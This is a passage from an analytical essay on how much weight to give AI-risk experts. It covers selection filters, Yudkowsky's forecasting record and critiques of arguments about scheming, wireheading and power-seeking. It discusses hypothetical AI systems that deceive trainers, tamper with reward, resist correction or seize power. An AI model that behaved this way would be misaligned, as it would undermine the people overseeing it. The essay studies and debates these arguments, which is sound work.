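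Evolutionary biology has the same filter. Hardly anyone who thinks evolution is absurd takes a doctorate in it, so a creationist could truthfully complain that nearly everyone who has studied the subject in depth was already sympathetic to it. Every field that people choose to enter has this filter, so finding it in the alignment community can't show that the community is wrong.

Biologists, however, can show bacteria becoming resistant to a drug, or fossils in rocks of the predicted age, to a doubter who hasn't sat through the earlier lectures. They don't have to rely on how many of them agree. An apologist has much less evidence of this kind. Alignment researchers are somewhere in between, since they can run experiments on today's AI systems but can't show anyone a takeover by a future one.

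### Why people leave

In Trammell's model, people stop listening because the arguments seem weak. But many people leave for reasons that aren't objections to the argument. Thinking about the death of everyone you know is unpleasant, and taking the risk seriously might mean giving up a career. Researchers in Gates's interviews who weren't interested in alignment work often said that they had other priorities or the wrong skills, or that the problem was someone else's to solve.

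Suppose that in each round a quarter of the audience leaves out of boredom or discomfort before the argument is finished, and 80% of the rest accept it. Then 60% still go on to the next round, and 78 people still believe the whole case at the end. But if everyone had stayed and accepted the arguments at the same 80% rate, 33% of the original audience would have believed the whole case instead of 7.8%. An outsider who knows only how many people were left after each round can't tell how many of the others rejected the argument and how many left before it was finished.

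The interviewer can act as a filter too. Gates tended not to ask people about working on alignment if they had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never arrive, because the question frustrated them. The answers to that question therefore come disproportionately from people who were already sympathetic.

Raemon, another LessWrong user, objected that the quality of the criticism matters as well as the number of critics. Over about four years he had read replies to the case for AI risk, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and he took the critics less seriously because many of the replies didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought that a strong filter leaves very little to learn from it, because people who dropped out after the first round will naturally misunderstand the third, even if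 they were right to drop out. Noosphere89 added, in the believers' favor, that if only a few people can follow a difficult argument, a small group that is right will look much like a small group misled by a filter.

### Filters among sceptics and AI developers

The 400 people who left after the first round all think the case is weak, and none of them has heard the second. If they mostly talk to one another, they will rarely meet anyone who can answer their objections. AI researchers can easily be in this position. In Field's (2025) survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third step of the basic argument.

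In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to classify the kinds of scepticism about AI risk and analyse their root causes. He drew parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggested ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. This approach makes sense if the danger is well established. If it isn't, explaining why people doubt the danger has the same weakness as explaining why people believe in it, because the doubters may be right whatever caused their doubt.

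Staff at AI companies have a reason to play down the danger, since their salaries and shares depend on building the technology. Someone who thinks the next model could kill everyone is also less likely to apply for a job there, and may resign, as Coxon did. Both effects should leave the companies with calmer staff. Yet *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* found no large difference between industry and academic researchers in their sympathy for the arguments in Gates's interviews. In a larger 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, industry researchers were more worried than academic ones.

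Defenders can fairly point out that pay doesn't explain this. But AI companies also attract people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, and in Gates's interviews, believing that human-level AI would arrive was nearly a precondition for worrying about it. An engineer who thinks the technology will soon stall has less reason to join a company built around it. So these companies lose some of the most frightened people and some with the best reasons for calm, and nobody has measured which loss is larger.

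### How much agreement is worth

The model shows that a majority among the well-read is weak evidence until someone measures the filter. Suppose people accept each round 70% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false, and we start with even odds. If we pick someone who has heard all five rounds and learn that she accepted the last, the odds rise only to 1.4 to 1, or 58%. If we instead pick someone at random from the original 1,000 and learn that she accepted all five, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Her belief is much better evidence because we didn't pick her from only the people who had stayed.

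With enough fully informed people, even small differences would add up, but only if those people's errors were largely independent and we knew what acceptance rates to expect. Nobody knows those rates for AI risk. If clever people can make a false claim sound as convincing as a true one, the rates would be the same in both cases, and agreement would not be evidence that the claim is true.

It also isn't clear who counts as fully informed. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some participants may think AI risk matters without fully understanding why or having heard strong counterarguments. These people stopped listening early because they were convinced, and a simple tally of the community would count them as experts. But the filter doesn't remove everyone who disagrees, since the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* found more dissent than expected among people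 who had stayed.

Some people already allow for this informally. Another commenter on Sempere's essay described deferring "at a discount" to knowledgeable people with high estimates and ending up at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. The same commenter noted that if outsiders routinely discount what insiders tell them, insiders have a reason to give more extreme numbers. The size of the discount is also a guess, because nobody has kept a list of the people who looked into AI risk and left, or asked them why. Researchers can avoid the guess by recruiting people before they have an opinion and paying them to hear both sides to the end.

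## How good is the forecasting record of the best-known voices?

A newcomer who can't judge the arguments about AI risk could follow whoever has been right before. Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate, because he was warning about AI long before most of the field existed. Several people have checked how well his old predictions turned out.

### Garfinkel's examples

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel says he thinks Yudkowsky's arguments deserve careful reading, but that his risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. As evidence, Garfinkel cites a series of Yudkowsky's dramatic forecasts.

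In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to cause human extinction by default and saw no way to prevent this except building a superintelligent AI first. Garfinkel believes this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

By 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was designing a new programming language, Flare, for the purpose and promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI appeared by the predicted dates. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on the team's designs, though he admits he only skimmed some of them.

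Garfinkel's remaining examples are harder to score. They include Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff, the roughly 50% chance of doom he gave in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had important gaps, and his use of a mathematical "coherence argument" about how intelligent systems behave. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the clear misses into account. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but his writing about that period mostly explains why he was slow to see that AI itself was dangerous.

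Critics of the post compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that young decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also found the forecast strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today. The similarity makes the earlier forecast relevant, but a forecast from 1999 is weak evidence about the judgement of a man who is now 47.

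A bigger problem is how Garfinkel chose the examples. He called them "cherry-picked" and expected a full review to be more favorable to Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. But a critic could find a hundred misses even in the record of someone who got 90% of a thousand forecasts right.

After a long discussion, Garfinkel listed four things he would do differently:

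- He would either defend his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves or drop it. The post had never weighed the misses against Yudkowsky's early insights and long study of the subject.
- He would explain where the examples came from. A few years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists, and had come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He then used the examples that came to mind first.
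- He would say more clearly that high confidence in a sudden takeoff was unreasonable in the 2000s, whatever happens in the end.
- He would add caveats to the coherence example or remove it.

He stood by his view that the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. That seems fair for the two clear misses, since Yudkowsky built his early career on those predictions. The misses are a good reason not to take a 99% estimate from him at face value, but they can't show that he forecasts worse than other people, because nobody has gone through other people's old mailing lists in the same way.

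### Originality and calibration

Ngo thought this was the wrong way to judge a pioneer. He wrote that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most people with cleaner records got them by never making big claims, often because they lacked the early insights. He argued that hindsight also makes those insights look easy, so people who learn the case for AI risk today don't realise how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's place. Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" contained a long list of agreements, which Ngo expected many other alignment researchers to share and counted as a success for Yudkowsky.

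Hence his advice to follow Yudkowsky on which ideas to take seriously, and the weight he put on effective altruists' shift towards those ideas. To show how little the exact probabilities matter, Ngo imagined a project whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right. Yudkowsky puts the chance at 90% and Ngo at 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, and then gives it 30% of the weight, arrives at:

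0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is only about twice Ngo's own figure, and he thought a factor of two would rarely change a grant decision. Shah called this a crazy way to compare projects. He argued that nobody would choose between deworming and cash transfers just by asking how likely the supporters of deworming are to be right.

Ngo has a point about pioneers, but cranks have mixed records too. A mixed record is a reason to trust someone only if other people thought the successes were unlikely.

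Garfinkel replied that Ngo had conflated whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, which Garfinkel didn't dispute, with whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. The second question depends on his calibration, meaning whether the things he calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Garfinkel thought the community had already settled that AI risk was worth taking seriously, so it needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

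The first person to take a theory seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true. Garfinkel's examples were the theory that Covid escaped from a laboratory and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. He also asked readers to imagine that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that the same ideas had occurred to everyone by accident. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his estimates would be as reliable as they are now.

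A made-up example shows how both men could be right. Suppose a pioneer names ten dangers that everyone else ignores and gives each a 90% chance of being real, while everyone else gives each 1%. Three turn out to be real. A common score for forecasts is the average squared error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

| Forecaster | Probability for each danger | Average squared error |
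|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 90% | 0.57 |
| Everyone else | 1% | 0.29 |
| Someone who takes the pioneer's list but lowers the odds | 30% | 0.21 |

The pioneer has the worst score, even though nobody else would have found the three real dangers. The best forecaster uses the pioneer's ideas but is less confident in them. Ngo recommended something close to this, but choosing 30% rather than 60% or 5% requires knowing how often the pioneer has been wrong, which Garfinkel was trying to find out.

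### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecasts come from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which began on a blog in 2008 and fills more than 700 pages in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" using some deep new insight to write an AI that could improve its own code. Within weeks or even hours, the AI would far surpass everything else in the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the improvements would spread through the whole economy.

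Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons much too weak for such an extreme prediction. They included the small size of the human genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte, and the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to a small change in design. Garfinkel was less fair about an exchange in which Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, but Garfinkel quoted this answer only in a footnote.

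1a3orn, a LessWrong critic of the field's reasoning, scored both debaters in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
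| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a well-designed AI do without most accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No, many small ones | Depends on the reading |

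1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better, but thought a reader could reasonably call the result anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Hanson's lead is smaller than it looks in the table, because two of his three points come from the same correct guess, that AI designs would become more alike. He also predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing and never needed Cyc.

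It has since become harder to say who was right about human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. But the language models that followed learned from a large share of what people have written, which seems to fit Hanson's view better. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models learn first from human writing and then improve by a method closer to AlphaGo Zero's, so their success partly supports both men's views.

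Neither debater gave many dates or probabilities, so their predictions were open to interpretation afterwards. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had vindicated his side of the debate, because it had a simple design and could do many different things. 1a3orn searched the book for a clear prediction of this kind and found none. One reader of 1a3orn's post suggested that a prediction may be no better than astrology if people still argue about whether it came true after the evidence is in.

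### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano did better in November 2021, when they put probabilities on a question with a deadline. They asked whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, on terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano also gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth.

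AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025, the last year allowed. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in July, two days after OpenAI announced its own. Willison (2025) noted that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

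Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so he earned what Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit". Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that result. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 would take about seven independent wins the size of Yudkowsky's.

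Both forecasts were poor, with squared errors of 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored with a forecast of 50%. One commenter on the wager had forecast 30%, and another thought most deep-learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. If that was right, the result is better evidence of Christiano's caution than of any special foresight by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also expected too little this time, which complicates Garfinkel's picture of him as someone who always expects too much too soon.

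Christiano had said beforehand that, after a gold medal, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, though by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Few people in this dispute commit themselves so clearly. But he also warned that the wager was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two men had looked for a short-term question more directly related to takeoff but hadn't found one.

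### Fast and slow progress since 2022

The other famous voices have mixed records too, and some of them underestimated how fast AI would progress. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, two years after the book came out. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still hiring them in 2025. Yet until shortly before he left Google, he thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away.

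METR's time horizons allow a more systematic check. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

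People in the alignment community have often been wrong about the exact pace, in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, although it was growing about 50% faster than its historical rate. It passed eight hours in February 2026, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

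Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. By November her first forecast looked better than her second, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would raise 27 hours to about 62, still well below her second forecast. The doubling time was much more reliable and changed by less than 10% however ErnestScribbler did the analysis.

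A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent gains more impressive, but is also a reason not to extend the trend line very far.

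AI has advanced in mathematics even faster than the people who expected fast progress had predicted in writing. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The conjecture, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When Yudkowsky and Christiano made their wager in November 2021, both thought an AI would probably fail to win gold in a school contest by 2025. The proof does not especially support either man's forecasts, but it is very hard to reconcile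 with forecasts that AI would soon stall.

Sceptics made several such forecasts. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was right that language models would go on making things up, but wrong if he meant that progress was about to stop. Some economists expected AI to speed up AI research very little, because researchers would run short of computing power for their experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest versions of the economists' view, though a shortage of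 computing power could still slow progress later.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also belongs to the alignment community, so accepting its figure is a form of deference, although METR had much better access than any outside critic.

Other sceptical claims have held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared popular forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of real research tasks their models could complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's measure overestimated that length by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, overestimated it by a factor of more than 100. Yet *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used METR's estimate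 of the research speed-up to argue that progress was several months ahead of the same scenario. Because a forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, choosing the measure afterwards is another form of cherry-picking.

Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, wasn't surprised. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had warned that the speed-up in AI progress since 2024 may not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming.

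On the whole, people who expected rapid progress have done better since 2022 than people who expected it to stall. The most useful sceptics said where AI would remain weak.

### Sudden or gradual takeoff

AI progress has been fast, but so far it fits the gradual takeoff that Christiano expected much better than the "brain in a basement" scenario. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used to train AI doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase in eight years. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a mind about as clever as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer of the time. The most capable systems now come from large companies with enormous computing budgets, and people were paying to use weaker versions years before anything close to superintelligence existed.

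Yudkowsky has suggested that AI needs so much computing power only because researchers aren't clever enough to do without it. That may be true, but nobody can check it until someone finds a much more efficient method. The evidence so far should make people less confident in a sudden takeoff without ruling it out. Suppose someone began 90% sure of a sudden takeoff, and thinks that years of heavy investment and useful products are three times as likely if takeoff is gradual. Their odds should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which leaves them 75% sure.

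The speed-up at Anthropic partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. AI is now helping to improve AI, which is what drives Yudkowsky's scenario, but this is happening inside a big company that spends heavily on computing. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster, so Hanson was right that one project's improvements would be useful to others. But if companies keep their best methods secret, one of them could still get far ahead, as Yudkowsky feared, though not for the reason he gave.

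### Being right about AI and being right about extinction

Someone can predict a technology well and still be wrong about whether it will lead to disaster. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that, without limits on nuclear weapons, China and several other countries would have them within six years and some of the bombs would go off within ten. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Snow's defenders could reply that warnings like his helped bring about the arms treaties of the 1960s. Alignment researchers also hope their warnings will help prevent the disasters they predict, which would make their forecasting record look worse.

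A good record of forecasting AI progress mostly supports the first step in the basic argument for AI risk, that companies will succeed in building systems that outperform people. Ruth, in the earlier example, gave that step a 90% chance and arrived at a total of about 20%. If the events of 2026 raised her first figure to 99%, her total would rise only to about 22%, because she already expected AI to become very capable. Her remaining doubts are about what goals such systems would have and whether people could control them.

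The same news matters far more to someone who doubted that AI would get this far. If he agreed with Ruth on the last four steps but gave the first only 10%, his total was about 2%. Raising that step to 99% increases his total tenfold, to the same 22% as Ruth's. So sceptics who said that superintelligence was too distant to worry about have much more to rethink than those who expected powerful AI but thought it would be easy to control.

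The extinction forecasts are nearly impossible to score. Garfinkel could mark the nanotechnology prediction wrong because it had a date. Yudkowsky's 99.5% has none, so only human extinction could settle it. Huang's "complete nonsense" is no easier to test. Hanson puts the risk below 1%, but each year that people survive is only weak evidence that he is right. Someone who put the risk at 20%, spread evenly over 75 years, would still see about a 97% chance of surviving the next decade. Ten safe years would therefore favour Hanson by only about 1.03 to 1.

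Forecasts about the intermediate steps would be much more informative. Researchers and sceptics could each say in advance how often they expect new models to resist correction or hide their aims. Shlegeris has at least given a deadline, with his "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will end normal life within a year. If it doesn't, that will count only slightly against him, since he thought it probably wouldn't happen.

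## Have the founding arguments held up?

For years, the alignment community relied on theoretical arguments, many of them older than today's language models, to predict what goals very capable AI systems would have and whether people could correct them. Some alignment researchers now think that several of the best-known arguments are mistaken, and one says he lost thousands of hours of work because of the mistakes.

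### Did Bostrom misunderstand reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, training software scores the result, and the score, called a reward, guides changes to the program. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that this typically means creating a system that "seeks to maximize a reward signal". He argued that once such a system was clever enough, it would get the most reward by seizing control of the signal, like a student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade. Bostrom called this failure wireheading and thought it made reinforcement learning look unpromising.

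In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) called this nonsense. Turner, who studied reward functions for his doctorate, pointed out that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls how strongly the software changes the model. For example, if a model writes a program that passes its tests, the software makes the model a little more likely to do the same thing again. After many rounds, the model may have learned to write good programs, or programs that fool the tests. Neither requires the model to care about the reward, or even to represent it.

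Bostrom's prediction also held up poorly, since reinforcement learning from human feedback became one of the best tools for getting AI systems to do what people want. Turner thinks that because of such early errors, the field wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours, including thousands of his own, which he spent proving theorems about why AI systems would seek power.

Turner's account of his own work is good evidence that the mistake misdirected him. His figure for the whole field is a guess, and Christiano is an obvious counterexample. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback within a few years of *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom's low opinion of the method evidently didn't stop him.

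The mistake also predates Bostrom. Turner found the same language in a 1996 text by a reinforcement learning researcher, and he suspects that it goes back to engineers in the 1950s who talked about minimising cost. If he is right, Bostrom made the mistake because he trusted the standard wording of mainstream computer science, so he was deferring to that field and not to Yudkowsky.

Some readers thought Turner had gone too far. One pointed out that programs such as AlphaGo do search for the moves that score best. Turner answered that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was still extremely good with the search switched off, and that direct optimisation had never worked at scale. A better objection, from another reader, was that tampering with the reward would itself earn a high reward, so training would reinforce it if a model ever stumbled on a way to do it. A model that understood its own training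 might then come to aim at the score. On this view wireheading could develop under some conditions, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's.

### Counting possible schemers

Turner's main target was an argument about scheming. Carlsmith set out a version of it in a long report, without fully endorsing it:

1. An AI system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
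2. A schemer could have almost any long-range goal, because behaving well in training would help it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example was a network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. A network could get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest. The number of ways to do this has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them fail on new problems. By the counting argument, the network should have memorised its 992 answers and learned nothing about addition (overfitting), but in fact such networks do well on problems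 they have never seen.

Bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on anything else. Many of these were very similar internally to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training strongly tends to miss the bad ones, and a simple count ignores that tendency. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising by itself was perhaps 0.1% or less.

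Hubinger replied in the comments that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* had counted behaviours when it should have counted the programs that produce them. In his example of fitting a line to some points, a huge number of different programs draw the same line, even though there seems to be only one way to draw it and many ways to memorise the points.

Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and training picks one at random from those that fit the data. The general rule takes only 5 bits. The other 15 are filler, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings implement that rule. Memorising the data takes 12 bits, and the last 8 determine the answers to new questions, so there are 256 ways of behaving, with one string for each. Memorising therefore accounts for 256 times as many behaviours as the rule, but the rule accounts for 128 times as many programs. A proper count, which counts programs,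 predicts that networks will learn to add rather than memorise. Hubinger argued that the failure of the crude count, which counts behaviours, had no bearing on scheming.

But we can't learn much about scheming from the proper count either. With the same 20-bit strings, suppose that an honest system takes 10 bits to write and a schemer takes 8, because any goal will do for a schemer, however simple. Schemers then outnumber honest systems by 4 to 1. If planning ahead and keeping up a deception take another 4 bits, the ratio is reversed. Nobody knows the real lengths, or how closely real training resembles a random choice among programs. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand the inside of neural networks well enough to do the count effectively, and said he had no airtight proof that deception was likely. He also thought scheming unlikely in models that have only learned to predict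 text, and was more worried about what later training does to them.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle about a circle to explain why "a random mind" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose one. The puzzle is to find the probability that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

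One reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals however one divided them up. The post's author replied that, of all the possible DNA strings that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. Similarly, whether training favours goals that people can live with depends on how the training works. The author still thinks that counting possible goals provides some evidence, which seems right. It is a reason not to assume that an AI system will have good goals, but it can't justify a figure like 99%.

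Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said his p(doom) would change substantially if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus. He also wrote that these arguments had received far too little direct attention given how central they were to the debate. This reflects well on Carlsmith but rather badly on the community, which had already worried about scheming for years.

Experiments may be more useful than either kind of count. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described one by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the program learned to go right and ignore the coin. It had picked up the wrong goal, much as the pessimists expect, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the practice rounds fixed the problem. This worked because the researchers knew what was wrong and could safely practise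 the right case, whereas nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to seize power during practice.

### Does a capable agent have to maximise something?

Yudkowsky also used an argument from decision theory. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three cents less. A sensible agent avoids such losses by ranking its options consistently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger result for options that involve chance. If an agent's choices obey a few plausible rules, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, such that the agent always chooses the option with the highest average utility.

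The worrying conclusion depends on two more steps. First, a very capable AI system wouldn't waste resources in ways people could notice, so it would look to us like a utility maximiser. Second, a system that maximised almost any utility function would seek power, since power is useful for most ends.

In 2018 Shah objected that every possible system is a utility maximiser, including a robot that does nothing but twitch. A utility function can score the robot's history by giving a point for each twitch it was going to make and none for anything else, and the robot then scores perfectly. It also can't be exploited, because it has no goals. So maximising a utility function can't by itself imply seeking power. The fruit trader could also avoid exploitation, by preferring a life with a lot of swapping to one without. The conclusion that a system will seek power requires the assumption that it has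 preferences about how the world turns out, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly correct, though he thought the matter more complicated than Shah had made it seem. Grace argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), but she defended only a force towards having goals, which is a weaker claim than that a capable system must have them.

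Other defenders say that Shah missed the point, because training provides the missing assumption. Developers reward results, and a system that goes round in circles gets worse results than one that doesn't. Training therefore removes any preference for doing so, however consistent that preference might be in theory. This is a good argument, but it is a different one. Unlike a theorem, it depends on how people build AI systems, so experiments could show it to be wrong.

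Shah thought people would probably build AI systems with goals because such systems are useful, and he became more confident of this as reinforcement learning improved. He never said that AI was safe, but he wanted people to stop treating a practical forecast as a mathematical result. About a year after his original post, he wrote that he didn't think the community had accepted this point yet.

Critics can also get this argument wrong. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel included it among Yudkowsky's mistakes until comments from Shah and another reader showed him a more charitable way to read Yudkowsky.

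### From chatbots to agents

Turner limited his essay to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback. He explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to act on their own. A reader asked him about a system that is rewarded for results over an extremely long period of reinforcement learning, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all sorts of situations. Turner agreed that such training might well be dangerous. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, though he didn't think it obviously led to disaster.

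The leading systems of 2026 are much closer to the reader's description than to Turner's chatbots. They work for hours on software and mathematics, and companies trained them to do this partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. In 2024, one commenter already doubted that "light" still described how companies trained GPT-4 and Claude 3.

Turner's corrections still stand, but most of the reassurance he drew from them doesn't carry over to current agents. It is still wrong to say that reward automatically makes a system want reward, or that training will produce schemers because there are more possible schemers. But he had also said that without those arguments we needn't expect scheming and could treat AI systems as tools that do what we ask. That is much less certain for a system trained by rewarding it for getting results by whatever means it can find.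 Turner seems to have anticipated this, since the first danger on his list was people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

Turner also insisted that people had worried that simply making models bigger would produce schemers, and that they couldn't now pretend to have meant agents all along. Some probably did mean agents. The reader who questioned him said that many people who worried about scheming expected long training on outcomes to be the best way to build powerful AI. But anyone whose fear began with the counting argument and now rests on agents should be able to say when their reasons changed, and whether their estimate of the risk changed too.

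Ruth, the careful reader in the earlier example, can do this with her five steps. Suppose she based her 70% for the second step, that AI systems end up with unintended goals, on the counting argument, and her 80% for the third, that they seek power, on the theorem. Without those arguments she might say 40% and 60%, and her total would fall from about 20% to about 9%. If she then learned how companies train agents and raised the third step back to 80%, the total would rise to about 12%. Someone whose total stayed at 20% throughout would need to explain why.

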